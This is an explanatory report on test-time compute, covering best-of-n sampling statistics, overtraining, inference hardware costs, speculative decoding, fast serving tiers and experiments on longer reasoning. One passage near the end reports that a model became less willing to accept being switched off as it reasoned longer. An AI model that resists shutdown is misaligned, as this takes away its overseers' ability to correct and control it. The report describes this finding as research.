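In many tasks, such as writing an essay or a fast program, answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A system can produce n candidates and keep the best. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best candidate is the mean plus a number of standard deviations that depends only on n.

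This number grows slowly because the chance that one candidate lies more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). About one of n candidates will reach the level where this chance is 1/n, which is roughly t = √(2 ln n). This estimate is somewhat too high for practical values of n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, for n between 2 and 100 million.

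| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Rough estimate √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

If a model's essays average 60 points with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 essays scores about 72 or 73 and the best of 10,000 scores about 79, so the extra 9,900 essays raise the best score by less than seven points.

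These figures assume a judge that always recognises the best candidate. With an imperfect judge, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two hypothetical judges, one that picks the better of two candidates 79% of the time (a correlation of 0.80) and one that does so 61.5% of the time (a correlation of 0.35). The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to do as well on average as the better judge does with 8, so improving the judge can help more than a hundredfold increase in attempts.

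The same statistics apply to waiting times. In *First Finish Search* (2025), the system runs chains of thought of varying length in parallel and stops as soon as one ends. If the chains take ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, the first of 100 ends after about five minutes. Increasing the number of chains to 10,000 saves less than three more minutes.

The expected best result improves slowly as candidates are added, so a few attempts that each use more compute can beat many that use less. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use the normal model to calculate when this happens. The compute needed for 200 small attempts is enough for 20 attempts that are ten times as large. The expected best is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean for 200 attempts and 1.87 for 20. If both kinds of attempt vary equally,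 the larger attempts have the higher expected best once their average is more than 0.88 standard deviations above that of the small ones.

Wang and colleagues checked the model on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors and formalising a mathematical proof. They compared single AI agents with teams of ten at the same total budget, and the model correctly predicted which would do better on nine of the tasks. It was mostly wrong on tasks where scores were far from normally distributed. In a task about placing advertisements, single agents averaged 62 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 17.9. Given those figures, the model predicts that the best of 100 agents will score about 107. A few failed runs with very low scores had raised the standard deviation without making high scores more likely.

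### Training a model for repeated sampling

Developers face a similar choice between attempts that use little compute and attempts that use a lot when they decide how large a model to train. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, named after a language model from 2022. For a fixed amount of training compute, the rule is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable weights in the model). Overtraining means using a smaller model and many more tokens than this. The rule doesn't account for compute used after training, when a smaller model needs less for each attempt.

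*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated attempts to the calculation. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts per question. Training takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token in each of k attempts takes about 2Nk. With both budgets fixed, a smaller N allows a larger D and k.

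In the main comparison, the training budget was 2.56 × 10^19 operations and the test-time budget was 2 × 10^9 operations per token position. Within these budgets, a model with 901 million parameters can train on about 4.7 billion tokens and make one attempt. A model with 37 million parameters can train on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter, and make 27 attempts.

Roberts and colleagues predicted the best choice in two ways. One extends the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the correct answer:

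loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is a minimum that no amount of compute removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. The last term is the power law in k that Schaeffer and colleagues explained. The other method predicts coverage directly. Simply inserting the model's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty, so Roberts and colleagues let p vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean and spread depend on N and D.

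They fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both methods led to much smaller and more heavily overtrained models than the Chinchilla rule does. To test the methods, they refitted them to the 85 more conventionally trained models and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The loss formula's predictions were off by 2.8% on average and the coverage method's by 8.4%, and both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

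The best overtrained model also had higher coverage than the conventional choice on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%. On some other tasks both scores were very low, such as 0.14% and 0.07% on a set of school science questions. After further training on three of the tasks, the overtrained models still had higher coverage, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly.

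All of these models are tiny by current standards. Roberts and colleagues extrapolate their curves to training budgets of 10^25 operations, about 400,000 times their largest experiment, and list tests at larger scales as future work. Their compute formula also leaves out the extra computation attention requires for long texts. It assumes large and small models write equally long answers, which may not hold if a small model needs a longer chain of thought.

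The recommendation also depends on how the final answer is selected. The calculation counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, and it sets aside no compute for finding that attempt. This assumption suits tasks with a reliable checker, such as formal proofs. If the answer is selected by a vote or an incomplete set of tests, a larger model could be the better choice. The small model's correct answers may be too rare to win the vote, and more of its answers that pass the tests may be wrong.

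## Hardware measurements: how fast one line of reasoning can run

Making more attempts does not make any single attempt faster. A 10,000-token chain of thought normally needs 10,000 forward passes in a row, which take 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 500. The time for each pass depends on how quickly the hardware can read the model's weights from memory, do the arithmetic, and exchange results between chips.

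### One token's path through the machine

A chip's arithmetic units can hold only a small part of a large model at once, so the chip must reread the weights from memory for every forward pass. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models), can read about 3.3 terabytes per second from memory and perform about 10^15 operations per second.

A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which take 4.8 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the model can write at most about 206 tokens per second.

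Several chips can share the work of reading the weights. Suppose a larger model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and runs on eight chips that each read 8 terabytes per second. Each chip reads its 12.5 gigabytes in 1.6 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 640 tokens per second. But each chip then has only part of the result of each multiplication, and several times in every layer the chips must combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. If these exchanges add one millisecond per token, the speed drops to about 390 tokens per second. Sixteen chips would halve the reading time but not the exchange time, raising the speed to about 560. Adding more chips could never raise it to 1,000, because the exchanges alone would still take a millisecond per token.

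The 100 gigabytes in this example are the active weights, the ones the model uses to process a given token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The total weights of such a model may be several times larger than its active weights.

### Sharing each pass among many users

Once a weight has reached the arithmetic units, the chip can use it for many requests at little extra cost. Providers therefore process requests in groups called batches. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

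break-even batch = (bytes per parameter × operations per second) / (2 × bytes read per second)

On an H100 with two-byte parameters, this is about 300 requests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 300 users can each receive 206 tokens per second, or about 62,000 in total. With 600 users, the arithmetic takes twice as long, so each user receives only 104 tokens per second and the total hardly changes.

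In this simple case, a batch of up to 300 requests slows nobody down, but in practice requests start to slow at much smaller batch sizes. One cause is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each request's earlier text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The chip must read this cache for every new token, and requests with different texts cannot share it. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. A request with 100,000 tokens of earlier text has a cache of about 36 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such requests, the caches take longer to read than the weights.

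Mixture-of-experts models lose some of the benefit of batching because different requests use different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, a single request needs an eighth of the experts' weights at each step. A batch of eight needs about 66% of them on average, and a batch of 32 needs almost all.

Larger batches also give chips more data to exchange. Erdil estimates that a batch of 100 requests per GPU can add about 16 microseconds to every exchange between eight H100s, and a large model needs hundreds of exchanges per token. A provider therefore has to run small batches to serve each user quickly, which leaves much of the arithmetic capacity idle and makes each token more expensive.

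### Why adding chips stops helping

An earlier theoretical argument, which Erdil discusses, suggests that running a model faster should cost little. Multiplying a batch of inputs by a matrix of weights involves three dimensions: the rows of the matrix, its columns, and the batch. If a provider halves all three, the work splits into eight blocks for eight GPUs. Each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic but handles a quarter of the data, because each table of numbers extends along only two of the three dimensions.

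If data movement limits the speed, using eight times as many GPUs finishes the multiplication in a quarter of the time. Speed quadruples, while the cost per token only doubles. Repeating the split would give 16 times the original speed for four times the original cost, and this pattern would continue without limit.

The argument ignores latency in the network. Even a tiny message takes some time to travel from one chip to another, and dividing the work further does not shorten that delay. Erdil first adds this delay to a simple model for short texts, in which network bandwidth is unlimited and every token uses all the weights. Each layer has four multiplications that depend on each other, with an exchange after each. A message between neighbouring GPUs takes about one microsecond, and the number of GPUs in each exchange grows with the square root of the total. For batches up to the break-even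 size, this gives

time per token = 4L × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

Here L is the number of layers, N the number of GPUs, W the size of the weights in bytes, and B the number of bytes each GPU can read per second. The table below applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, running on H100s. The last column compares the GPU time per token with the time reading alone would take, for a fixed batch size.

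| GPUs | Exchange (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second per user | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 195 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 59 |

Beyond 26 GPUs, adding more increases exchange time by more than it reduces reading time, so the model has a maximum speed no matter how much money is spent. The last rows are too pessimistic because providers would connect very large numbers of GPUs in a way that makes exchanges faster than the formula assumes, but the delay would still grow.

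For large models, Erdil derives an approximation for the shortest possible time per token:

shortest time ≈ 3 × (exchange delay)^(2/3) × (reading time on one GPU)^(1/3)

The exchange delay here is 4L microseconds. Doubling the memory speed shortens the time per token by about 20%, while halving the exchange delay shortens it by about 37%. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, but doubling the width of each layer increases it by only about 60%, because more chips can share a wide layer.

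The available data fit the approximation fairly well. Groq makes chips that read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. The approximation predicts a speedup of 2.9, the cube root of 24, and Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based one. If the number of layers grows slowly with model size, the formula also implies that time per token rises roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Pope and colleagues, cited by Erdil, measured best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for versions of Google's PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Based on the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, a square-root law predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

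Erdil's full model adds limited network bandwidth, caches, mixtures of experts and more realistic delays. Starting a data exchange between chips takes 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software. Llama 3 70B needs 320 exchanges per token, so the startup delay alone adds 2.2 milliseconds per token, however little data the chips send.

These limits make speed much more expensive than it would be under the argument that ignores latency. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Erdil's calculations give two efficient ways to run Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights. One provides 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens, and the other provides 83 tokens per second at $0.70. The second is 20% faster and costs 35% more per token. If latency were ignored, the same speedup would raise the cost by about 10%.

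Generating tokens at the maximum speed costs far more per token than generating them at half that speed. For Llama 3.1 405B with one-byte weights, Erdil calculates a maximum of 122 tokens per second, with 48 GPUs serving a single request. At the same rental price, that costs about $219 per million tokens, compared with $1.31 at half the speed, when eight GPUs serve 58 requests at once. These figures somewhat overstate the difference in cost, because a few more requests could share the 48 GPUs with little loss of speed.

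Erdil checked his calculations against 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed of AI services. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B. This is slower than the simple model's maximum. However, it is faster than the full model allows at that price if every token needs its own pass, even with one-byte weights. Erdil infers that the provider was probably getting more than one token from each pass.

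### Drafting with a smaller model

Speculative decoding is the most common way to do this. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, one after another. The large model then processes all of them in a single pass, as it does when it reads a prompt, and calculates the probability that it would have written each one. For a single user, this pass takes hardly longer than a pass for one token, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle.

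The system accepts or rejects the drafted tokens in order. Let q be the probability the small model gave a drafted token, and p the probability the large model gives it. The system accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model did.

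Suppose the next word in an answer can only be "bean" or "cube". The small model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the large model 60% and 40%. The small model drafts "bean" 90% of the time, and the system accepts two thirds of these drafts, so "bean" appears 60% of the time. The system replaces the rejected drafts, which are 30% of all cases, with "cube". The small model drafts "cube" in another 10%, so "cube" appears 40% of the time. Every word has the same probability as if the large model had written it, so speculative decoding produces answers faster without making them better or worse.

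Let a be the probability that the system accepts each drafted token, and g the number of drafted tokens. One pass of the large model always produces at least one token, since it supplies a replacement if the first draft fails. It produces a second token if the first draft passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If all g drafts pass, the large model has also calculated the probabilities for the position after them, which gives one more token. The average number of tokens per pass is therefore

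1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is 3.4. Erdil's version leaves out the extra token at the end and gives 2.95.

The speed-up is smaller than 3.4 because drafting takes time. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds for the large model and 1 millisecond for the small one, a round with four drafted tokens takes 14 milliseconds and produces 3.4 tokens. That is 4.2 milliseconds per token, or 2.4 times as fast as without drafting. With 20 drafted tokens, a round takes 30 milliseconds and produces only 5.0 tokens, because the system usually discards most of a long draft. A round cannot average more than 1/(1 − a) tokens, or 5 in this case, however long the draft is.

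For pairs of Llama models, Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the models and the text. At a rate of 0.8, he calculates that Llama 3 70B speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost, while Llama 3.1 405B with two-byte weights doubles from 35 to 71 at a 12% higher cost. The best batch sizes are smaller than without drafts, because drafts use some of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go to other users' requests.

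Providers can also store each weight with fewer bits, so there is less data to read. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits to 4 raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost by two thirds. Unlike speculative decoding, this changes the model slightly, so its answers may get worse.

### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models fill in or revise a whole block of tokens in each pass, instead of writing from left to right. If a model completes a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it produces eight tokens per pass. For a single user, each pass may take little longer than one that generates a single token, because 256 positions require about as much arithmetic as 256 users who each need one token, and this is below the H100's break-even batch of about 300. But the diffusion model uses this capacity for one user, so the gain in speed again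 reduces throughput.

The model can fill in only so many tokens per pass before quality drops. If it fills two neighbouring blanks at once, it cannot base either choice on the other. A model that gives "coffee bean" and "sugar cube" equal probability could therefore produce "coffee cube". More passes can help it avoid or correct such errors, but at one pass per token the speed advantage is gone. The results and the theorem on diffusion from Liu and colleagues suggest that a few passes are enough for some tasks, but that a long chain of dependent steps must still be computed in order, for example in text that the model writes block by block.

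### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras, an American chip company, reduces the reading time by using SRAM, a type of memory that sits right next to the arithmetic units. Chipmakers normally print many processors on a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer almost whole and uses it as a single chip with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. But SRAM takes up far more space per gigabyte than the memory GPUs use and costs far more to make, according to the newsletter article *Cerebras*.

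A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras places successive layers on successive wafers, as Er (2026) describes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on the company's website. The weights stay in place, and each token's data passes from wafer to wafer. Additional wafers make room for larger models. They also raise throughput, because each wafer can work on other users' tokens while a given token is on another wafer, but they don't shorten the path of a single token.

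Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4 in August, a system with three wafers. Each wafer can read 43.2 petabytes per second, about 13,000 times as much as an H100, so it can read its entire memory in about one microsecond. Sending data from one wafer to another takes as little as two microseconds. The company claims more than 4,400 tokens per second for a single user of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It says this is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, which implies about 150 tokens per second for the slowest GPU system in the comparison.

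At 4,400 tokens per second, each token takes about 230 microseconds. If the hardware performs as specified, reading the weights and sending data between wafers should take only a small part of this. Most of the time must go to other things, such as moving data within a wafer or waiting for one operation to finish before the next can start, so faster memory would probably help little. The manufacturer claims 4,400 tokens per second for a fairly small model and notes that speed varies with the model, the length of the text and the configuration.

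### Advertised speeds and prices

AI companies now sell the same model at different speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras hardware and generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as the company's Standard service. Only selected customers had access, and OpenAI did not announce a price.

At the end of September, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. This version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, according to a post on Nvidia's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). A tier several times faster than Standard therefore does not require wafer-scale chips. Astra Ultrafast reaches 300 tokens per second in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to *最高每秒 300 个词元* (IT之家, 2026), a report on a Chinese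 technology news site. Developers who use it through the API, the interface for other software, pay $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens.

*OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives Standard prices of $10 and $50 for Astra. It also reports that the Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, generates up to 350 tokens per second. OpenAI also sells a less extreme option, which its *Fast mode* documentation describes.

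| Service | Top speed (tokens per second) | Maximum speed relative to Standard | Price relative to Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | not stated | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | 750 | 14 times | not announced |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 in Codex | 8 times in Codex, 6 times in the API | 6 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 350 | 8 times in Codex | 6 times |

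These are the sellers' own maximum figures, and actual speeds can be lower. For example, OpenAI does not guarantee latency for Astra in Fast mode and may move Fast requests to Standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. The table also cannot be used to judge which hardware is better. The preview on Cerebras was more than twice as fast as Astra Ultrafast on Nvidia chips, but they run different models, and larger models are slower on any hardware. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model, exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to the newsletter article.

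Prices per token rise almost as fast as speed. Through the API, Astra Ultrafast charges six times as much for the same answer and delivers it up to six times faster. An hour of continuous output costs up to 36 times as much, because the model writes up to six times as many tokens at six times the price. These prices do not show how much the extra speed costs OpenAI, since companies can charge more for a service simply because customers value it.

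### Faster tokens and faster tasks

Most users care about how long a whole task takes, and writing tokens is only part of that time. Cerebras measured the time to finish whole tasks on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, set to medium reasoning in both cases, finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast with Ultrafast as with Standard processing, with no loss of quality.

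Amdahl's law can turn this into an estimate of how much of the original time went to writing tokens. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout and everything else took as long as before, the accelerated share f satisfies

5.6 = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/14)

This gives f = 0.88. The other 12% of the time might include running programs, opening files and waiting for network connections. If the estimate is right, even a model that wrote instantly would finish these tasks only 8.7 times as fast.

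The estimate is only illustrative because it uses the maximum ratio, 14, and Er does not give the ratio during the test. If tokens came ten times faster on average, f would be 91%, and if seven times faster, 96%. The two versions may also have written different amounts of text or called tools a different number of times. Other parts of the task, such as processing the prompt, may have sped up by a different factor.

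Some of the remaining time is easy to save. An agent that often calls tools may have to reconnect to the model after each call, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes how to keep one connection open instead.

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Cerebras also ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ultrafast took 11 hours 11 minutes and Fable 5 took 78 hours 27 minutes, seven times as long. According to Er, who used Artificial Analysis figures for Fable 5, Ultrafast generates tokens 11 times as fast. The two models ran in different coding tools and may have written answers of different lengths. The total time also depends on how many questions run at once, so it measures throughput at least as much as the latency of a single answer.

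A model can also finish sooner by writing less. The software company GitLab compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of programming tasks. Astra completed a typical run 43.4% faster and used 42.7% fewer tokens, so the shorter output could explain nearly all of the gain, even if Astra generated each token no faster. But Astra solved 63.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for Sol. A developer who has to repair or repeat the failed runs may lose much of the time saved.

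## Experiments on longer reasoning

The theorems on written steps show that some transformer can solve harder problems with a longer chain of thought. Experiments test whether models trained in practice do so, and measure how many tokens each gain in accuracy takes.

### What a reasoning model does with extra tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Suppose the task is to find the smallest odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The model might split the problem by finding a number with the right remainders first and checking whether it is odd later. It lists the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5 (3, 8, 13 and so on) and stops at 8, which leaves 2 when divided by 3. It then checks 8, finds that it is even, and backtracks. Adding 15 preserves both remainders,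 so the next candidate is 23, which is odd and meets all three conditions.

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a known answer many times, and a program marks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out the checking and backtracking, because checks become more common if attempts that include them succeed more often. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open Chinese model whose chains of thought grew longer during this kind of training while its accuracy rose.

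### One model at several budgets

OpenAI's o1 started this line of work in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also published a curve showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily each time test-time compute grew by the same factor.

o1 and GPT-4o differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the 62-point gap between them does not measure the value of longer reasoning. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress, because training changed both its weights and the length of its responses. If researchers vary the token budget of one fixed model, any change in accuracy comes from the budget or from how they impose it. This shows the effect of more tokens on that model, but a model trained differently might use them differently.

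OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, let users choose between three levels of reasoning effort. On the 2024 AIME, the company reported accuracies of 60.0% at low effort, 79.6% at medium and 87.3% at high.

The scoring method also affects the curve of accuracy against reasoning budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tests Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with reasoning budgets that double from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, plus a small allowance for the answer, and scores it in two ways. Under ordinary decoding, a response counts only if it is correct and ends within the budget. Under answer forcing, the model has to answer when the reasoning budget runs out. If the model has found the right answer but is still checking it at that point, it gets no credit under ordinary decoding but can get full credit under answer forcing. Ordinary decoding can therefore make extra tokens look more useful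 than they are.

### The cost of equal gains

Accuracy often rises by about the same amount each time the number of tokens grows tenfold. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly using 1,000 tokens per question and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase. The table assumes a speed of 50 tokens per second and a price of $50 per million tokens, the Standard output price that Exame gives for GPT-6 Astra.

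| Tokens per question | Accuracy | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 20 seconds | $0.05 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 33 minutes | $5 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 5.6 hours | $50 |

On a set of 100 questions, the first increase costs an extra $45 and produces ten more correct answers, or $4.50 for each. Each additional correct answer costs $45 with the second increase and $450 with the third.

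Faster hardware shortens the wait but does not change this pattern. At 300 tokens per second, the model can write 60,000 tokens in the time it previously needed for 10,000, and accuracy rises from 60% to about 68%. If the fast service also charges six times as much per token, the cost per question goes from $0.50 to $18.

One possible reason for the pattern is that problems need chains of very different lengths. If the required lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many problems need 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as need 10,000 to 100,000, the model solves the same number of additional problems with each tenfold increase in chain length. The gains must eventually end, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and some problems may be beyond the model at any length.

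### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to control how long a model reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from a Google reasoning model.

The resulting model, s1, writes a special marker when it finishes thinking and then gives its answer. To cut the thinking short, the software inserts this marker when the chain reaches a limit, and the model must answer from what it has written. To prolong the thinking, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", as in Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph experiments, and the model often rechecks its work. Muennighoff and colleagues call both methods budget forcing.

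On the 2024 AIME, s1 solved 15 of the 30 problems (50.0%) when it stopped by itself. It solved 16 (53.3%) when "Wait" was appended once or twice to prolong its reasoning, and 17 (56.7%) when it was appended four times, a gain of two problems. At six, accuracy levelled off and the model fell into repetitive loops.

Wu found that s1's accuracy rises with its token limit mostly because lower limits cut its reasoning short. He looked at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens for s1 and imposed similar limits on three other models, two of which had never trained on long chains of thought. Accuracy rose with the limit for all four models. The two without that training began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length they needed, while s1 could still be right with a third of its original text. Such a curve shows that interrupting a model harms its answers, which is true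 even of models that cannot use extra time.

Extending the chain of reasoning gave much less consistent results. The accuracy of s1 rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because the model kept changing its answers to a few problems. Wu illustrates this with a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. It first chooses 9.11, corrects itself to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after the next.

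Wu also averaged three runs for each of four other models:

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged by the second "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98% |

The gains are at most about three points, or one problem in 30. DeepSeek-V3 usually repeated its whole previous response word for word. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on other model families and with other keywords, and they too report that it helps in some cases but not in others.

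Training can also remove a model's ability to benefit from a larger budget. *Budget Internalization* studies a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. Such training improves accuracy within the budget, but the model loses gains from longer reasoning. Adding "Wait" made the model write more but did not restore those gains.

### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

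More tokens can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to provoke this and tested nine reasoning models from 2025. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason, using phrases such as "think harder" together with a token budget or an effort level. In the natural setup, they left the amount of reasoning to the model, collected five responses to every question, and sorted them by length.

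The simplest task describes someone who has an apple and an orange, then asks how many fruits they have. One to five irrelevant statements, for example about probabilities, separate the description from the question. The answer is always two, and nearly every model gets it right with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both setups. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

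The chains of thought suggest how this happens. The models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. When the question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they tended to apply the known solution to a trivial question. On these questions, o3 did better with more distracting statements, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

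Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Adding a few examples of real students with their grades largely removed the effect.

On logic-grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4 improved at first in the controlled setup, then got worse, then recovered. In the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1.

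Longer reasoning also changed some models' answers about themselves. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with much more, while o3's rate of agreement rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected longer reasoning to cause problems on them. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models kept their high accuracy when they reasoned longer. The experiments therefore show that extra reasoning can do harm, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

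### Length, difficulty and wrong turns

Wrong answers tend to have longer chains of thought than correct ones, but this alone does not show that length causes errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 10,000 on hard questions and gets 40% right. Long chains would look harmful, even if the model would have solved only 10% of the hard questions with 1,000 tokens.

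The natural setup avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question, but an early mistake may still make a response longer because the model keeps trying to resolve the resulting contradictions. In that case, the error causes the length, and stopping the model sooner would not correct the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this explanation for one of their results. They sampled responses from s1 repeatedly until one fitted within a length limit, and the accuracy of the accepted responses fell as the limit rose.

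The controlled setup provides better evidence of causation because the researchers set the reasoning budget before the model starts. Claude Opus 4's losses on the counting task also appear in this setup, so longer reasoning probably caused them. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% does not appear in it, so early mistakes may explain much of that fall. Gema and colleagues interpret the larger effects on logic puzzles in the natural setup as a sign that models allocate their own reasoning badly, but early mistakes could produce the same pattern. The controlled setup is still imperfect, because the requested budget had only a modest effect on the actual length, and an instruction to think harder may change how a model reasons as well as how long.

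Whether longer reasoning hurts accuracy also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the accuracy unstable. With training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

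### Revisions that get stuck

A model that repeats its answer after every "Wait" is an example of a more general problem. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied runs in which a model produces answer after answer to the same problem, each time building on what came before. They tested three methods:

- With a reasoning cache, the model summarises its last answer and writes a new one using the summary.
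- In self-refine, it writes a critique of its last answer and then a revision.
- In recursive self-aggregation, it keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading a random selection of the old ones.

The first two methods ran for 60 rounds and the third for five, so each produced 60 answers.
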